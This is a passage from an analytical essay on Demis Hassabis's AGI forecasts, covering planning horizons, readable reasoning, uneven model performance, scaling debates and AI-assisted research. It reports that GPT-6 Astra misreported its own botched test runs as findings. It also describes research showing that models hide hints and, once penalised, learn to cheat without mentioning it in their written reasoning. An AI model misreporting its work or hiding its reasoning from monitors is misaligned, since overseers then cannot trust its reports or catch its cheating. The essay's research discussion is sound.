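The second version simulates a full year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500, and in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000. These results came before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, and newer models may well have closed much of that gap.

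Even a perfect result wouldn't settle Hassabis's claim, because an agent that can stay coherent for a year, as a multi-year plan requires, may still be unable to choose the right plan. The simulated year passes quickly and sales figures arrive every day, so an agent can do well by handling each week sensibly. It rarely has to accept a loss now for a gain much later.

Task length has a similar limitation, because it measures how much work a system can finish without help, while Hassabis was talking about how far ahead a system can plan. Choosing a pension, for example, may take only an afternoon, but the choice may matter for forty years. If the horizon were 40 hours in September 2026 and kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a work year of 2,000 hours around May 2028. That alone would not show that a system could plan a year ahead.

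Long-term planning may not require a separate ability. People rarely follow a ten-year plan as written. They choose a direction, work for a while and revise it, and an agent that plans well for a week and keeps good notes could do the same. This would work if each week's results showed whether the direction was right, but less well for a research programme that produces nothing for three years, where someone has to judge early on whether to continue. The weak results on METR's evaluation-design task suggest that agents still lag in this kind of judgement.

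Much of what Hassabis said about short plans is therefore out of date because of progress since April, including his remark that systems work over only one timescale. His claim about plans that run "many years into the future" remains untested, because no benchmark runs for years. A test of a five-year plan that started now would end in late 2031, after the date by which he expects AGI, and the model tested would be long out of use.

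### Reasoning that people can read

Hassabis later warned against AI systems that output tokens people can't read, "some kind of machine language that we couldn't understand". He said this would create a new vulnerability, and he thought most leading laboratories would agree to avoid it.

A model's written reasoning leaves out nearly all of the information in its internal state. Each token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the internal state behind that choice might consist of 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 131,000 bits. The model can still look back at stored keys and values from earlier tokens.

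In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tested Coconut, a method that feeds a small model's internal state back into the model as its next input, without turning it into a word. On a logic test that required searching through many connections, Coconut got 97% right, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. The internal state seemed to keep several possible next steps open at once, a little like a tree search. But on school mathematics problems, Coconut scored 34%, compared with 43% for written reasoning.

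A less drastic option is a looped model, which runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. Latent.Space calls GPT-6 Astra "lightly looped". Looping adds some computation that doesn't appear in the text, but the model still writes out its reasoning in words, token by token.

In Hassabis's chess example, he could tell that Gemini had identified the move as a blunder only because he read its reasoning. People would lose this kind of evidence if models stopped reasoning in words. From the move alone, he couldn't have known whether Gemini had misjudged the position or failed to look for alternatives, and those faults need different fixes.

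Readable reasoning also helps people catch deception, the trait Hassabis most wanted safety institutes to test for. An agent that plans to cheat on a long task usually has to work out how, and if it does this in writing, another program can check the text for signs of cheating. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several laboratories and institutes, including Legg, urged developers to preserve the ability to monitor reasoning this way, which they called fragile.

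A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer, even when it is in plain English. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it.

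Monitoring a model's written reasoning works best when the model can't do the task without writing down its steps, as with most long tasks today. If models get better at reasoning without writing it down, that protection would weaken, first on short tasks and then on longer ones. A safety institute could still test what such a system did, but it could discover a plan meant to run for years only by waiting for the system to act on it.

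## Uneven and inconsistent performance

Hassabis called current systems "jagged intelligences", meaning that their ability varies widely between tasks and with the wording of a question. A system can get a question right and then fail when someone rewords it, sometimes at "quite elementary things", as The Decoder quoted him. Stebbings gave the example of agents that fail when someone moves their files. Hassabis agreed, and said a general intelligence "shouldn't have those kinds of holes in it".

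A system can have one of these faults without the other. A pocket calculator can multiply but can't read, so its abilities are extremely uneven, but it always gives the same answer to the same sum. Testers look for uneven ability by comparing results on different tasks, which requires a common measure, usually how well people do. They look for sensitivity to wording by comparing results on different versions of one task, and they don't need a human baseline because they already know how the right answer should change, if at all.

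An average score doesn't distinguish uneven performance from inconsistent performance. Suppose a test has five versions of every question and two models each score 80%. One model solves the same 80% of the questions in every version. The other has an independent 80% chance of solving each version of each question. The first model gets all five versions right for 80% of the questions, and the second does so for about 33% ($0.8^5$).

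### Changing the wording of a problem

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They took 100 problems from a popular set of school mathematics questions and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 problems that required the same steps as the originals.

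Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. One likely reason is that the original questions, or close copies, had been in the training data. The paper also stressed how much each model's score varied between the 50 tests. For Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, the best and worst differed by more than 12 points. But chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model has an 80% chance on each of 100 questions, the standard deviation of its score is

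$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4$$

and the best and worst of 50 such tests will typically be about 18 points apart, or somewhat less if some questions are easier than others.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on problems like this fell from 95% to 63% for GPT-4o and from 95% to 77% for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

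In 2025, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues edited 279 difficult competition problems so that each looked much the same but the original method no longer worked. The accuracy of o1-mini, another early reasoning model, dropped by 16 percentage points, partly because models still applied the old method. The edits went beyond rewording, so the new problems may simply be harder, but the result shows that a model can recognise a problem without checking whether it has changed.

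Testers also have to ask each version several times, because a model's answers vary even when the wording stays the same. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that repeating a task can produce "wildly different results", especially if it has many steps. If a model gets one wording right nine times out of ten and another only twice, the wording matters. A model that gets each right five times out of ten is unreliable whatever the wording, but someone who asked each version only once would still see it get one right and the other wrong half the time.

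All the models in the Apple and competition-problem experiments are far behind today's, and the public evidence on how 2026 models handle rewording is much less direct. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, thinks the unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). If he is right, the elementary failures that Hassabis described in April had become rare in at least one model by November. But a person who asks a question once and gets a good answer doesn't find out whether another wording would have failed.

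How testers present a task can greatly affect a model's score, as it did when GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3 with two different setups. But the higher score came with a more powerful set of tools, according to Fortune (2026), so the comparison doesn't show how rewording a task affects performance.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Two models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design,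 law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

Epoch AI found a much larger gap when it tried to automate its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would set for a human colleague. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October.

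In November, Epoch published results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the benchmark index, but Hong found that Fable averaged 17 points higher than Astra's 65% on Epoch's tasks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable got much better at this work within weeks, while Astra's average didn't improve.

A model that meets 65% of the requirements may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because it may have met the easy ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but still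 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

A model with a high average score can also complete very few tasks in full. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it meets all 20 only about once in 50 attempts. At 97%, it would succeed more than half the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and a colleague can fix some faults in two minutes, but the same effect could mean that companies see little benefit for a long time and then a lot within a few months.

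Epoch's result slightly understates the models' ability, because the staff removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably at the first attempt. They now partly automate that step. If testers remove every task that models master, only the tasks they fail will remain. The test also covers only one organisation, which has its own house style and standards.

The Remote Labor Index applies the same strict standard to more kinds of work. It contains 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 together, in fields that include architecture, animation and audio. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each result with a paid professional's and count it only if it is at least as good. The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects at first. Eight months later, Fable 5 passed 16.1%, about twice as many as Claude Opus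 4.8, as The Decoder reported. Although 16.1% is still low for a model that could beat most people at mathematics, it is more than six times the earlier best score.

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own tasks in February 2026, and every attempt failed. One task was to rebuild an interactive web version of an economic model. In the account Epoch AI published, he gave AI a 10% chance of doing this by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027.

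### Scoring general ability by faculty

Researchers have also tried to measure unevenness directly by dividing intelligence into faculties and scoring each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten domains drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain counts for 10% of the total, and a system that reaches 100% is an AGI.

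| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled in two years, to 57%, but the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Retrieval scored 4 because it covers what a model learned in training, including whether the model avoids making things up. Newer models would probably score higher in several domains, so the 57% is a poor guide to AI at the end of 2026.

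*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the domains lets great strength in one hide a complete absence in another. Invented scores for three faculties show the problem. The geometric mean multiplies the $n$ scores and takes the $n$th root,

$$\left(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n\right)^{1/n}$$

so a single low score pulls it down much further than it pulls down an ordinary average.

| Scores (maximum 100) | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
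|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 100, 100, 10 | 70 | 46 | 10 |
| GPT-5's ten domains | 57 | 0 | 0 |

If the third score is for memory, the system with 100, 100 and 10 might be brilliant at answering questions and useless as an assistant. The ordinary average makes it look as good as a system with no serious weakness. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) similarly argues against equal weights and doubts that a system which can't retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent.

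The geometric mean, however, can exaggerate small gains. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 1%, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 39, while its ordinary average would barely move. Neither number describes the improvement well. An average is reasonable when strengths can compensate for weaknesses, but the minimum matters most when a job needs every ability. Publishing all ten scores is safer than relying on one summary number.

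Even the zero for memory storage is debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues include under it the ability to remember a user's preferences and apply them later without a reminder. A chatbot that saves notes can do some of that, although its weights never change. Reynolds regards long context windows and external retrieval as ways to "fake persistence". Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it.

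Burnell and colleagues wrote their framework at Google DeepMind, with Legg among the co-authors, and published it three weeks before Hassabis's podcast appearance. It also has ten faculties:

- perception, generation, attention, learning and memory
- reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others.

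The proposed evaluation would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, it would report the percentage of those adults the system outperforms. It would not combine these results into an overall score, so a high result in one faculty couldn't offset a low result in another.

The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. DeepMind therefore launched a competition to create more, and Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. Learning is also on Hassabis's list of missing abilities.

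Neither framework has a separate score for consistency. Burnell and colleagues want each faculty tested in several formats. They treat variation between repeated attempts as a source of uncertainty in the score, whereas Hassabis considers it a fault in the system. A system could beat the median person on average in all ten faculties and still fail one time in five when someone rephrases a request.

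### Why the gaps exist

Gaps in the training data explain some failures well. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a model that has read thousands of them may learn to use every number it sees, including the five small kiwis. Epoch's tasks depend on habits and standards that exist mostly inside one organisation, so few models can have read much about them. More varied data should fix many of these gaps, but nobody can collect examples of every unusual situation in advance.

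Another explanation is that developers use reinforcement learning mainly where software can check the answer. This fits Epoch's finding that models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. But it doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 at mathematics and lost to it at software engineering, since software can check much of the work in both. Companies presumably also differ in which checkable tasks they train on most.

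Models may also fail to notice when their work is bad. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, with fifteen weeks of pages and tests. The next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident interpretations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but didn't notice any of them itself.

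So Fable could do better work but lacked the judgement to see that it should. In similar cases, GPT-6 Astra misread its own failed runs, and Gemini played a chess move that it recognised as a blunder. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Mollick's example is less clear, because his complaints told Fable more about what he wanted. He wasn't sure whether the fault lay with Fable's taste or his instructions.

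Poor self-monitoring probably matters most for users. Gaps in data or training create weaknesses, but a system that could detect its weaknesses could request help, try again or flag its uncertainty. Without better tests of metacognition, it's hard to know how close any model is to doing this reliably.

Human ability is uneven too by Hassabis's standard, and people are sensitive to wording. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students four cards, each with a drink on one side and a person's age on the other. The students had to choose which cards to turn over to check that everyone drinking beer was over 19. Nearly three quarters chose correctly. Hardly any did when the same logical problem was about letters and numbers.

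Requiring even performance from an AI system can also hold it to a standard that most people don't meet, such as scoring above the human median in all ten faculties of DeepMind's framework. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is higher, but most people would still be below the median in at least one faculty.

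Human unevenness also causes less trouble because human abilities tend to go together. An employer can safely assume that someone with a mathematics degree can count and will notice if a fifth of an experiment's results are missing. People can't safely make such assumptions about AI, since a model can solve a research problem and then misread its own failed test. If a model gets 90 out of 100 tasks right and fails only at one familiar kind, people can do those ten themselves, but if nobody can predict which ten it will get wrong, someone has to check all hundred.

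## Whether scaling is enough or new ideas are needed

Despite these gaps, Hassabis told Stebbings that nothing would replace foundation models, and that researchers would build whatever else AGI needs on top of them. He considers it an open question whether a foundation model will be "the key component only" or the whole system, according to *Demis Hassabis*.

Hassabis put the odds that something is missing at about even. At Y Combinator he said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some incremental innovation, or there might be one or two big ideas left to find. He didn't think there were more than that, according to StationLM. In January he had leaned further towards new ideas, telling Kantrowitz that "if you were to push me", he would expect AGI to need one or two big innovations.

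Hassabis expects some innovation either way, so the even odds are about how big the missing ideas are. His estimate is hard to check, even afterwards, because the size of an idea is hard to judge. Reasoning models, for example, sound incremental because developers made them by applying reinforcement learning, a decades-old method, to existing language models. But reinforcement learning produced much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss.

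### Two objections to language models

LeCun wrote in 2023 that large language models were "an off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. He later left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build world models instead. In one of his best-known arguments, he compares the data that children and language models learn from. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, which comes to $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. A large language model might train on 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text doesn't contain enough information for a model to learn how the world works.

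But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next, while a page of a physics textbook can sum up centuries of observation. People blind from birth also grow up as intelligent as anyone else, although they still learn by touching things and moving around, which a language model can't do.

Hassabis once held a view closer to LeCun's. According to McDowell, he told his Stanford audience that the success of transformers with language was probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years. He hadn't expected a system to learn language from the internet without acting through a robot or in a simulation. He suspects that language contains more information about the world than linguists thought. People who rate a chatbot's answers also pass on a little of their experience of the world with each rating.

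LeCun has also argued that a language model risks an error with every token, so long answers almost inevitably drift from the truth. This argument was stronger before reasoning models learned to catch their own mistakes. If errors only accumulated, AI could hardly have produced the long proofs of late 2026.

Richard Sutton objects to the way language models learn, in one long stage that ends before anyone uses them. "All learning is continual", he told Sequoia Capital, and he finds it odd that the field needs a special term for it. He and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always an approximation that it has to keep correcting. They also call synthetic data, which developers generate with models or simulators, "a big mistake". Sutton thinks language models amount to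 roughly a quarter of intelligence.

On this view, continual learning has to be the basis of the whole system, so developers can't add it to a finished model, as Hassabis hopes they can. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed Sutton, paraphrases him as saying that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn Excel.

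Sutton's argument is strong for agents that have to adapt to one particular workplace. But frozen models have gone much further than his estimate of a quarter suggests. He and his colleagues have also tested continual backpropagation only on networks far smaller than the leading language models.

### The case for existing methods

Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, comes close to arguing that existing methods are enough. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still believed a hypothesis he had written down in 2017 and called "The Big Blob of Compute". It holds that clever techniques matter much less than compute, plenty of varied data, long training, an objective that keeps working at scale, and numerical stability. Amodei thinks Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* makes essentially the same point. The essay argues that general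 methods that exploit growing compute beat methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton and Amodei draw opposite conclusions about language models from it, probably because these models exploit compute but also learn from text that people wrote.

Amodei expects reinforcement learning to repeat the history of pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of text, mostly fiction, and didn't generalise well. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and did much better. Reinforcement learning likewise began with mathematics competitions, then expanded to programming, and is now spreading to many other tasks. Amodei said the practice environments that Patel mentioned are meant to make models generalise and don't have to cover every skill.

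He admitted there is a "genuine puzzle" in how much data models need, since people don't read trillions of words. His tentative answer is that people start with brains that evolution has shaped, while a model starts with random weights. Pretraining therefore has to provide some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn in a lifetime. Once trained, a model can learn quickly from its context window.

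Amodei thought that broad training and learning in context "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he said he didn't know for sure and there might be gaps. He saw a good chance that Anthropic would solve continual learning within a year or two, but expected most of the economic value to come without it.

His main example was programming, where a new employee might need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read it into its context window and start work. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory of the job, and few other jobs have one.

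A rough calculation supports Patel. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which a person reading 250 words a minute would finish in 50 hours, or just over six working days. Six months of full-time reading would cover about 20 million tokens. That is about 20 times what today's million-token windows hold, which is not an absurd gap. But by Hassabis's estimate, a million tokens cover only 20 minutes of live video. Amodei's argument therefore works best for jobs where someone has already written down what a newcomer needs to know. A film editor, for example, learns a director's taste by watching cuts and seeing which ones the director rejects, and little of that is written down.

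Amodei and Hassabis disagree less than their forecasts suggest. Both think existing methods might be enough. Amodei's remaining doubt is about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. These are close to the scientific and artistic creativity that Hassabis includes in his definition of AGI.

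### A long list and a short forecast

A list of five unsolved problems seems hard to reconcile with a forecast of five years, especially since researchers have worked on most of these problems for decades. The five are continual learning, memory, planning, consistency and world models. If each has an independent 80% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving them all is

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

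If one advance would solve all five, the chance stays at 80%. The table shows how much the chance depends on the number of separate advances AGI needs.

| Chance of each advance in time | One advance | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |

With five independent problems, an 80% chance of solving all of them would require about a 96% chance of solving each one. Few people would be that confident about continual learning.

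Hassabis avoids this difficulty by assuming that far fewer than five ideas are missing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI needs no new big idea, a 25% chance that it needs one and a 25% chance that it needs two. If each idea has an 80% chance of arriving in time, the overall chance is

$$0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.8^2 = 86\%$$

This would fit his "very good chance" if scaling alone would be fast enough in the first case. His list and forecast are therefore consistent if most of the five problems share a solution.

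There is some evidence that several of them do. Reasoning at length helped models plan, combine facts from long texts, and keep one error from leading to more. Memory and continual learning are also connected. In self-distillation, a model trains its weights on what it can already do with an example in its context window, and the method worked better on larger models. So scaling may help with continual learning too, at least up to the 14 billion weights that Shenfeld and colleagues tested.

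But progress on one problem doesn't always bring progress on the others. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4 overall on the ten-domain test of general intelligence, but no better at storing new memories. Models that can prove famous conjectures still produce cluttered charts. Better reasoning also hasn't removed the need to train robots on recordings of the physical world.

This evidence fits AGI needing two or three separate advances better than it fits one or five. Longer and better reasoning may cover much of planning, consistency and the use of long contexts. Lasting learning from experience looks like a second problem, and predicting the physical world may be a third. If, for illustration, each advance had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of achieving all of them would be 64% for two and 51% for three. The advances wouldn't be fully independent, because more compute would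 help with all of them and a chip shortage would slow them all.

The list might also be incomplete, since Hassabis added continual learning to it only after January 2025. If AGI needs one more advance that nobody has listed, and that advance also has an 80% chance, the chance of achieving them all falls from 51% to 41%.

### His forecasts in 2026

Hassabis gave shorter forecasts as the year went on. The table gives each forecast in calendar dates, since "five years" from January ends earlier than "five years" from October.

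| When in 2026 | What he said | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| January, Davos | five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April, 20VC | "a very good chance" within five years | by 2031 |
| April, Y Combinator | about 2030 | 2030 |
| May, after Google's developer conference | around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029–2030 |
| June, Cannes | two to five years | 2028–2031 |
| October, *Wall Street Journal* | two to three years | 2028–2029 |

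The May forecast comes from Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, and the Cannes forecast from The AI Corner. In nine months, the middle of Hassabis's range moved more than four years earlier, from mid-2033 to spring 2029.

That probably exaggerates how much he changed his mind. According to the World Economic Forum, when the moderator of the Davos panel reminded him that he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Later in the panel he spoke of five to ten years. If half the probability falls before 2031, the middle of his forecast was at the near end of that range, and the change by October was less than two years. Kanchwala reports that the *Journal* gave his earlier 2026 estimate as three to five years, and that other outlets cited longer ones.

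Hassabis's definition of AGI may also have changed. In January, when he gave his longest forecast, he insisted that AGI include the physical skill of athletes. Reports of the October interview describe AGI in terms of human-level cognition and don't mention athletes. AGI that doesn't require physical skill might well arrive sooner.

Those reports don't mention any bottleneck being removed. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), a French news article, attributes Hassabis's confidence partly to progress with agents, and describes continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as still unsolved. According to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, he still thought AGI would have to think consistently and propose original ideas, unlike current models. So in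 his view, at least two of the gaps he had named that year were still open.

His reasons in May were also general and gave outsiders little to check. He told Axios that he was growing more confident that the industry had found the right technical path, because agents had begun to work and he could imagine how useful they would be in another year. At Stanford he said that several things he had expected later had already arrived. That can justify a shorter forecast even if every bottleneck remains, because the bottlenecks may be closer to being solved.

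### AI systems as researchers

AI could also shorten the list by doing some of the research itself. On the Davos panel, Hassabis said researchers would need to solve continual learning and world models if AI systems couldn't reach AGI by improving themselves. He wasn't sure they could do that without people. Self-improvement seemed feasible to him in software and mathematics because a computer can check the results quickly, but robots and other hardware would slow it down. In May he described the current stage to Axios as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers much more productive but models don't yet improve on their own.

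Estimates suggest that this help is growing. In February Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. In November METR, which had access to the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Amodei and METR estimated different things, so their results don't form a trend. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's estimate.

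The same month, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers a speed-up that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore a forecast by a company with good information, unlike METR's estimate of something that had already happened.

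Faster thinking helps only as far as researchers can test their ideas. If half the time on a project goes to waiting for experiments, researchers who think infinitely fast can at most double its speed. Economists describe the general case with a formula such as

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} \qquad\qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1 - \rho}$$

where $R$ is research output, $K$ is compute for experiments and $L$ is labour, from people or AI. The number $\sigma$, called the elasticity of substitution, measures how well one input can replace the other. Suppose AI increases labour a hundredfold while compute stays the same. If $\sigma$ is 2, research output rises about thirtyfold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and if $\sigma$ is close to zero, it hardly changes.

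Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), made the first empirical estimate of this number for frontier AI research. They got opposite answers from two models. In the basic model, compute and labour were strong substitutes, so automated researchers could greatly speed up progress without more chips. In the other, which took into account that experiments grow along with frontier training runs, $\sigma$ was about zero. They had little data, particularly on research compute and wages.

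Later work hasn't settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It gives a more optimistic view of whether ideas are becoming too hard to find, citing estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for a ratio that must exceed 1 for growing research labour to outpace the rising difficulty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds training compute, data and human labour to the possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, but deliberately leaves out compute for experiments, so its results can't settle the question Whitfill and Wu studied.

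Anthropic's experience counts somewhat against the pessimistic model. If a company can advance the frontier with training runs below $10^{26}$ operations, the experiments that prepare for those runs needn't keep growing either. But Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research. Automated researchers would produce many more ideas to test, so they could make compute a tighter bottleneck even while solving other problems on the list.

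They would probably help with some of the rest more than others. An experiment on forgetting in a small model takes little compute and has a clear score, so AI researchers could try thousands of variations. Showing that a frontier model can learn for a year without forgetting would take far more compute and possibly a year. Models are also better at well-specified tasks than at open-ended research, so if AGI needs a big new idea, current AI systems may be more useful for testing it than for finding it.

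### Who gains if ideas matter

Hassabis told Stebbings that the three or four leading laboratories were starting to pull ahead of the others, partly because their own coding and mathematics tools help them build the next generation of models. He expected laboratories that can invent new algorithms to gain a bigger advantage over the next few years, as the gains from existing ideas run out.

Google benefits if investors and potential recruits believe that new ideas may be needed. In the same interview, Hassabis credited Google's research groups with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry, and said "I would back us" to make any that are missing. If scaling is enough, that record matters less and money and chips matter more. Google also has plenty of both, so it depends less on the answer than a smaller laboratory would.

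His prediction had little clear support by the end of 2026. Patel told Amodei in February that the leading companies swapped places every few months, which is odd if good coding models give their makers a lasting advantage. Amodei replied that the advantage had only just become large enough to notice. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 still roughly tied on Epoch's index. Hassabis also estimated that open-source developers take about six months to work out and reproduce a new idea. If rivals can do the same, a laboratory would need another good idea about every six months to stay ahead.

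The other people in this debate have similar interests. LeCun and Sutton have each founded a company based on the approach they recommend, and Amodei sells models that rely on the methods he thinks may be enough. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that some of his peers were far too certain in public, and that people may be detecting ulterior motives such as raising money. He had admitted to Axios that he chose some of his own words to be "a little bit provocative" so that governments and economists would prepare.

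### The Einstein test

Hassabis's Einstein test could show whether AI can come up with a big new idea by itself. At Y Combinator, he described a system with knowledge only up to 1901 that would have to produce Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity. Kanchwala gives a different version, in which the knowledge stops at 1911 and the goal is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

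The later version would give the system a big head start on general relativity, because by 1911 Einstein had already published the theory's starting point, the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. The 1901 version would leave the system without evidence that Einstein had for one of his 1905 papers. His explanation of how light knocks electrons out of metal drew on measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902.

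There is also much less text to learn from. Nearly a million old books that Harvard's library released as training data in 2025 come to about 242 billion tokens, and some of them date from after 1901. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, that would suit a model with only about 12 billion weights. Newspapers and journals would add more, but a system could easily fail because it lacked data, not creativity. It could also pass unfairly if a modern preface to an old book revealed the answer, or if a researcher hinted at it by asking whether time passes at the same rate for everyone.

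Hassabis wants the system to find the question as well as the answer. In April he told the Y Combinator audience that AI was maybe a couple of years from solving something like the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI did so in about seven months. He had also said that devising a new set of problems that top mathematicians considered worth a lifetime of study would be much harder, and the proof doesn't show whether AI can do that.

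If a system passed the Einstein test, that would be strong evidence that creativity doesn't require another big idea, but it would show little about continual learning or consistency. Failing wouldn't show that the system was below human level in most respects, since almost every physicist alive in 1901 failed too. A fairer version would ask a current model for a new theory that physicists could test. The answer couldn't be leaked because it wouldn't be known yet, but the experiments might take years.
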